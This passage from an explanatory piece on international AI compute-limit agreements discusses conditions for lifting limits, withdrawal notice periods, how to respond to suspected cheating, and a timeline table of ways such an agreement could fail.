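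Finke examined eight international arrangements, on subjects from nuclear weapons to the ozone layer, and found that none specifies conditions for ending it entirely. Their exit provisions mainly cover a country that wants to leave before the goal is met. An AI agreement would need conditions for ending it, because many of its supporters want development to resume once it is safe.

Finke judges possible conditions for loosening a limit mainly by accuracy, meaning how well a condition tracks the real danger even when companies try to game it. Other criteria include how easily members can verify the condition and how much freedom it leaves each country. The table gives Finke's ratings and the main problem with each condition.

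| Condition for loosening | Accuracy | Verifiability | National freedom | Main problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Medium | High | Low | The limit may outlast the danger |
| A fixed date | Low | High | Medium | Developers can prepare to race on that date |
| Extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Members may dispute whether an event qualifies |
| No serious AI incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Someone could stage an incident, and safe use of old models says little about new ones |
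| A single global AI project | Medium | High | Low | It needs exceptional cooperation and could become very powerful |
| Progress in safety and preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Experts don't agree on how much is enough |
| Criteria that a new body proposes later | Not rated | Not rated | High | Members may reject them |

Finke's five-year plan uses the last of these, with a fixed deadline. It borrows from the 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, whose members first agreed to do research and left binding cuts for later. AI moves too fast for that order, so Finke would impose the limit first and decide later on the criteria for lifting it. Members would then raise the permitted training compute in steps, which would also limit any compute overhang.

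The default when members can't agree matters as much as the criteria. Under Finke's plan, the limit eventually lapses, so a country that wants to race only has to reject every proposal. The MIRI draft keeps the limit in place until the council changes it, and a country that wants to keep it can veto any fundamental change. The MIRI default is safer if the danger is real, but it is harder to get a government that doubts the danger to accept it, and that government may withdraw.

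The MIRI draft would require 12 months' notice of withdrawal, compared with Finke's four. Suppose a country outside the agreement acquires enough chips, builds a data centre in four months and trains a frontier model in another five. A member that gave notice when construction began could start its own training run when the outsider did if the notice period were four months, but if it were 12, the member would have to wait until three months after the outsider had finished. The longer notice works better against a member that wants to race, because the others could use the year to remove its ability to build superintelligence. The draft would oblige the withdrawing member to cooperate with this, though a country that had decided to race might refuse.

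### When one side suspects cheating

Early warnings are often wrong. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that the other country is cheating, and that spies report something suspicious in 80 per cent of cases when it is and 10 per cent when it isn't. After one such report, the chance of cheating is

(0.05 × 0.8) / (0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.1) ≈ 30 per cent

Withdrawing at that point would end a working agreement seven times out of ten. If an inspection that would catch 70 per cent of real violations then finds nothing, the chance of a violation falls from 30 per cent to about 11 per cent. If the other country refuses the inspection without a good reason, the chance rises. An inspection is therefore the sensible first step, provided it happens quickly.

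The next step could be a matching response. If inspectors found that China had exceeded a yearly budget by 20 per cent, the United States could exceed its own by the same amount until China returned to the limit. AI Futures Project suggests something similar for a purely American rule, which the government would tighten if China adopted similar limits and relax if China sped up. But matching works only if the side that kept to the limit can still catch up, so it suits a breach of a compute budget better than the secret training of a much more capable model.

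Withdrawal is the last resort, and countries often disagree about whether it is legitimate. North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but many members still don't recognise its departure. A country can also stop complying without leaving. Russia suspended its participation in the New START nuclear treaty, accusing the United States of non-compliance. An AI agreement should therefore specify what the other members may do after a suspension, including whether they may stop complying at once.

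### Quick failures and slow ones

The times below are rough. They use the same example chips and the estimates above.

| Failure | Time before it has a serious effect | Likely warning |
|---|---|---|
| A rival steals a model's weights | About an hour to copy 400 gigabytes at one gigabit a second | Possibly none |
| A member secretly uses a finished model for AI research | Days to weeks | Very little |
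| An outsider post-trains an open-weight model on 1,000 chips | Days | Very little |
| A member openly starts a forbidden run on 100,000 chips | About five months | Immediate |
| An outsider with enough chips builds a data centre and trains a model | About nine months | Visible construction |
| China catches up after an American halt | About a year | New Chinese models |
| Another country catches up after a US-China halt | A couple of years | Chip purchases and new models |
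| Better methods make small, hidden clusters dangerous | Several years, or less after a breakthrough | Published research, if researchers still publish |

Governments have time to negotiate over the slow failures, and even a five-month training run is long enough for an inquiry, an inspection and sanctions. But a five-day deadline for answering questions is useless once someone has copied a model. Countries would therefore have to secure their most capable models before agreeing to a limit, and keep inspectors close enough to notice secret use within days.
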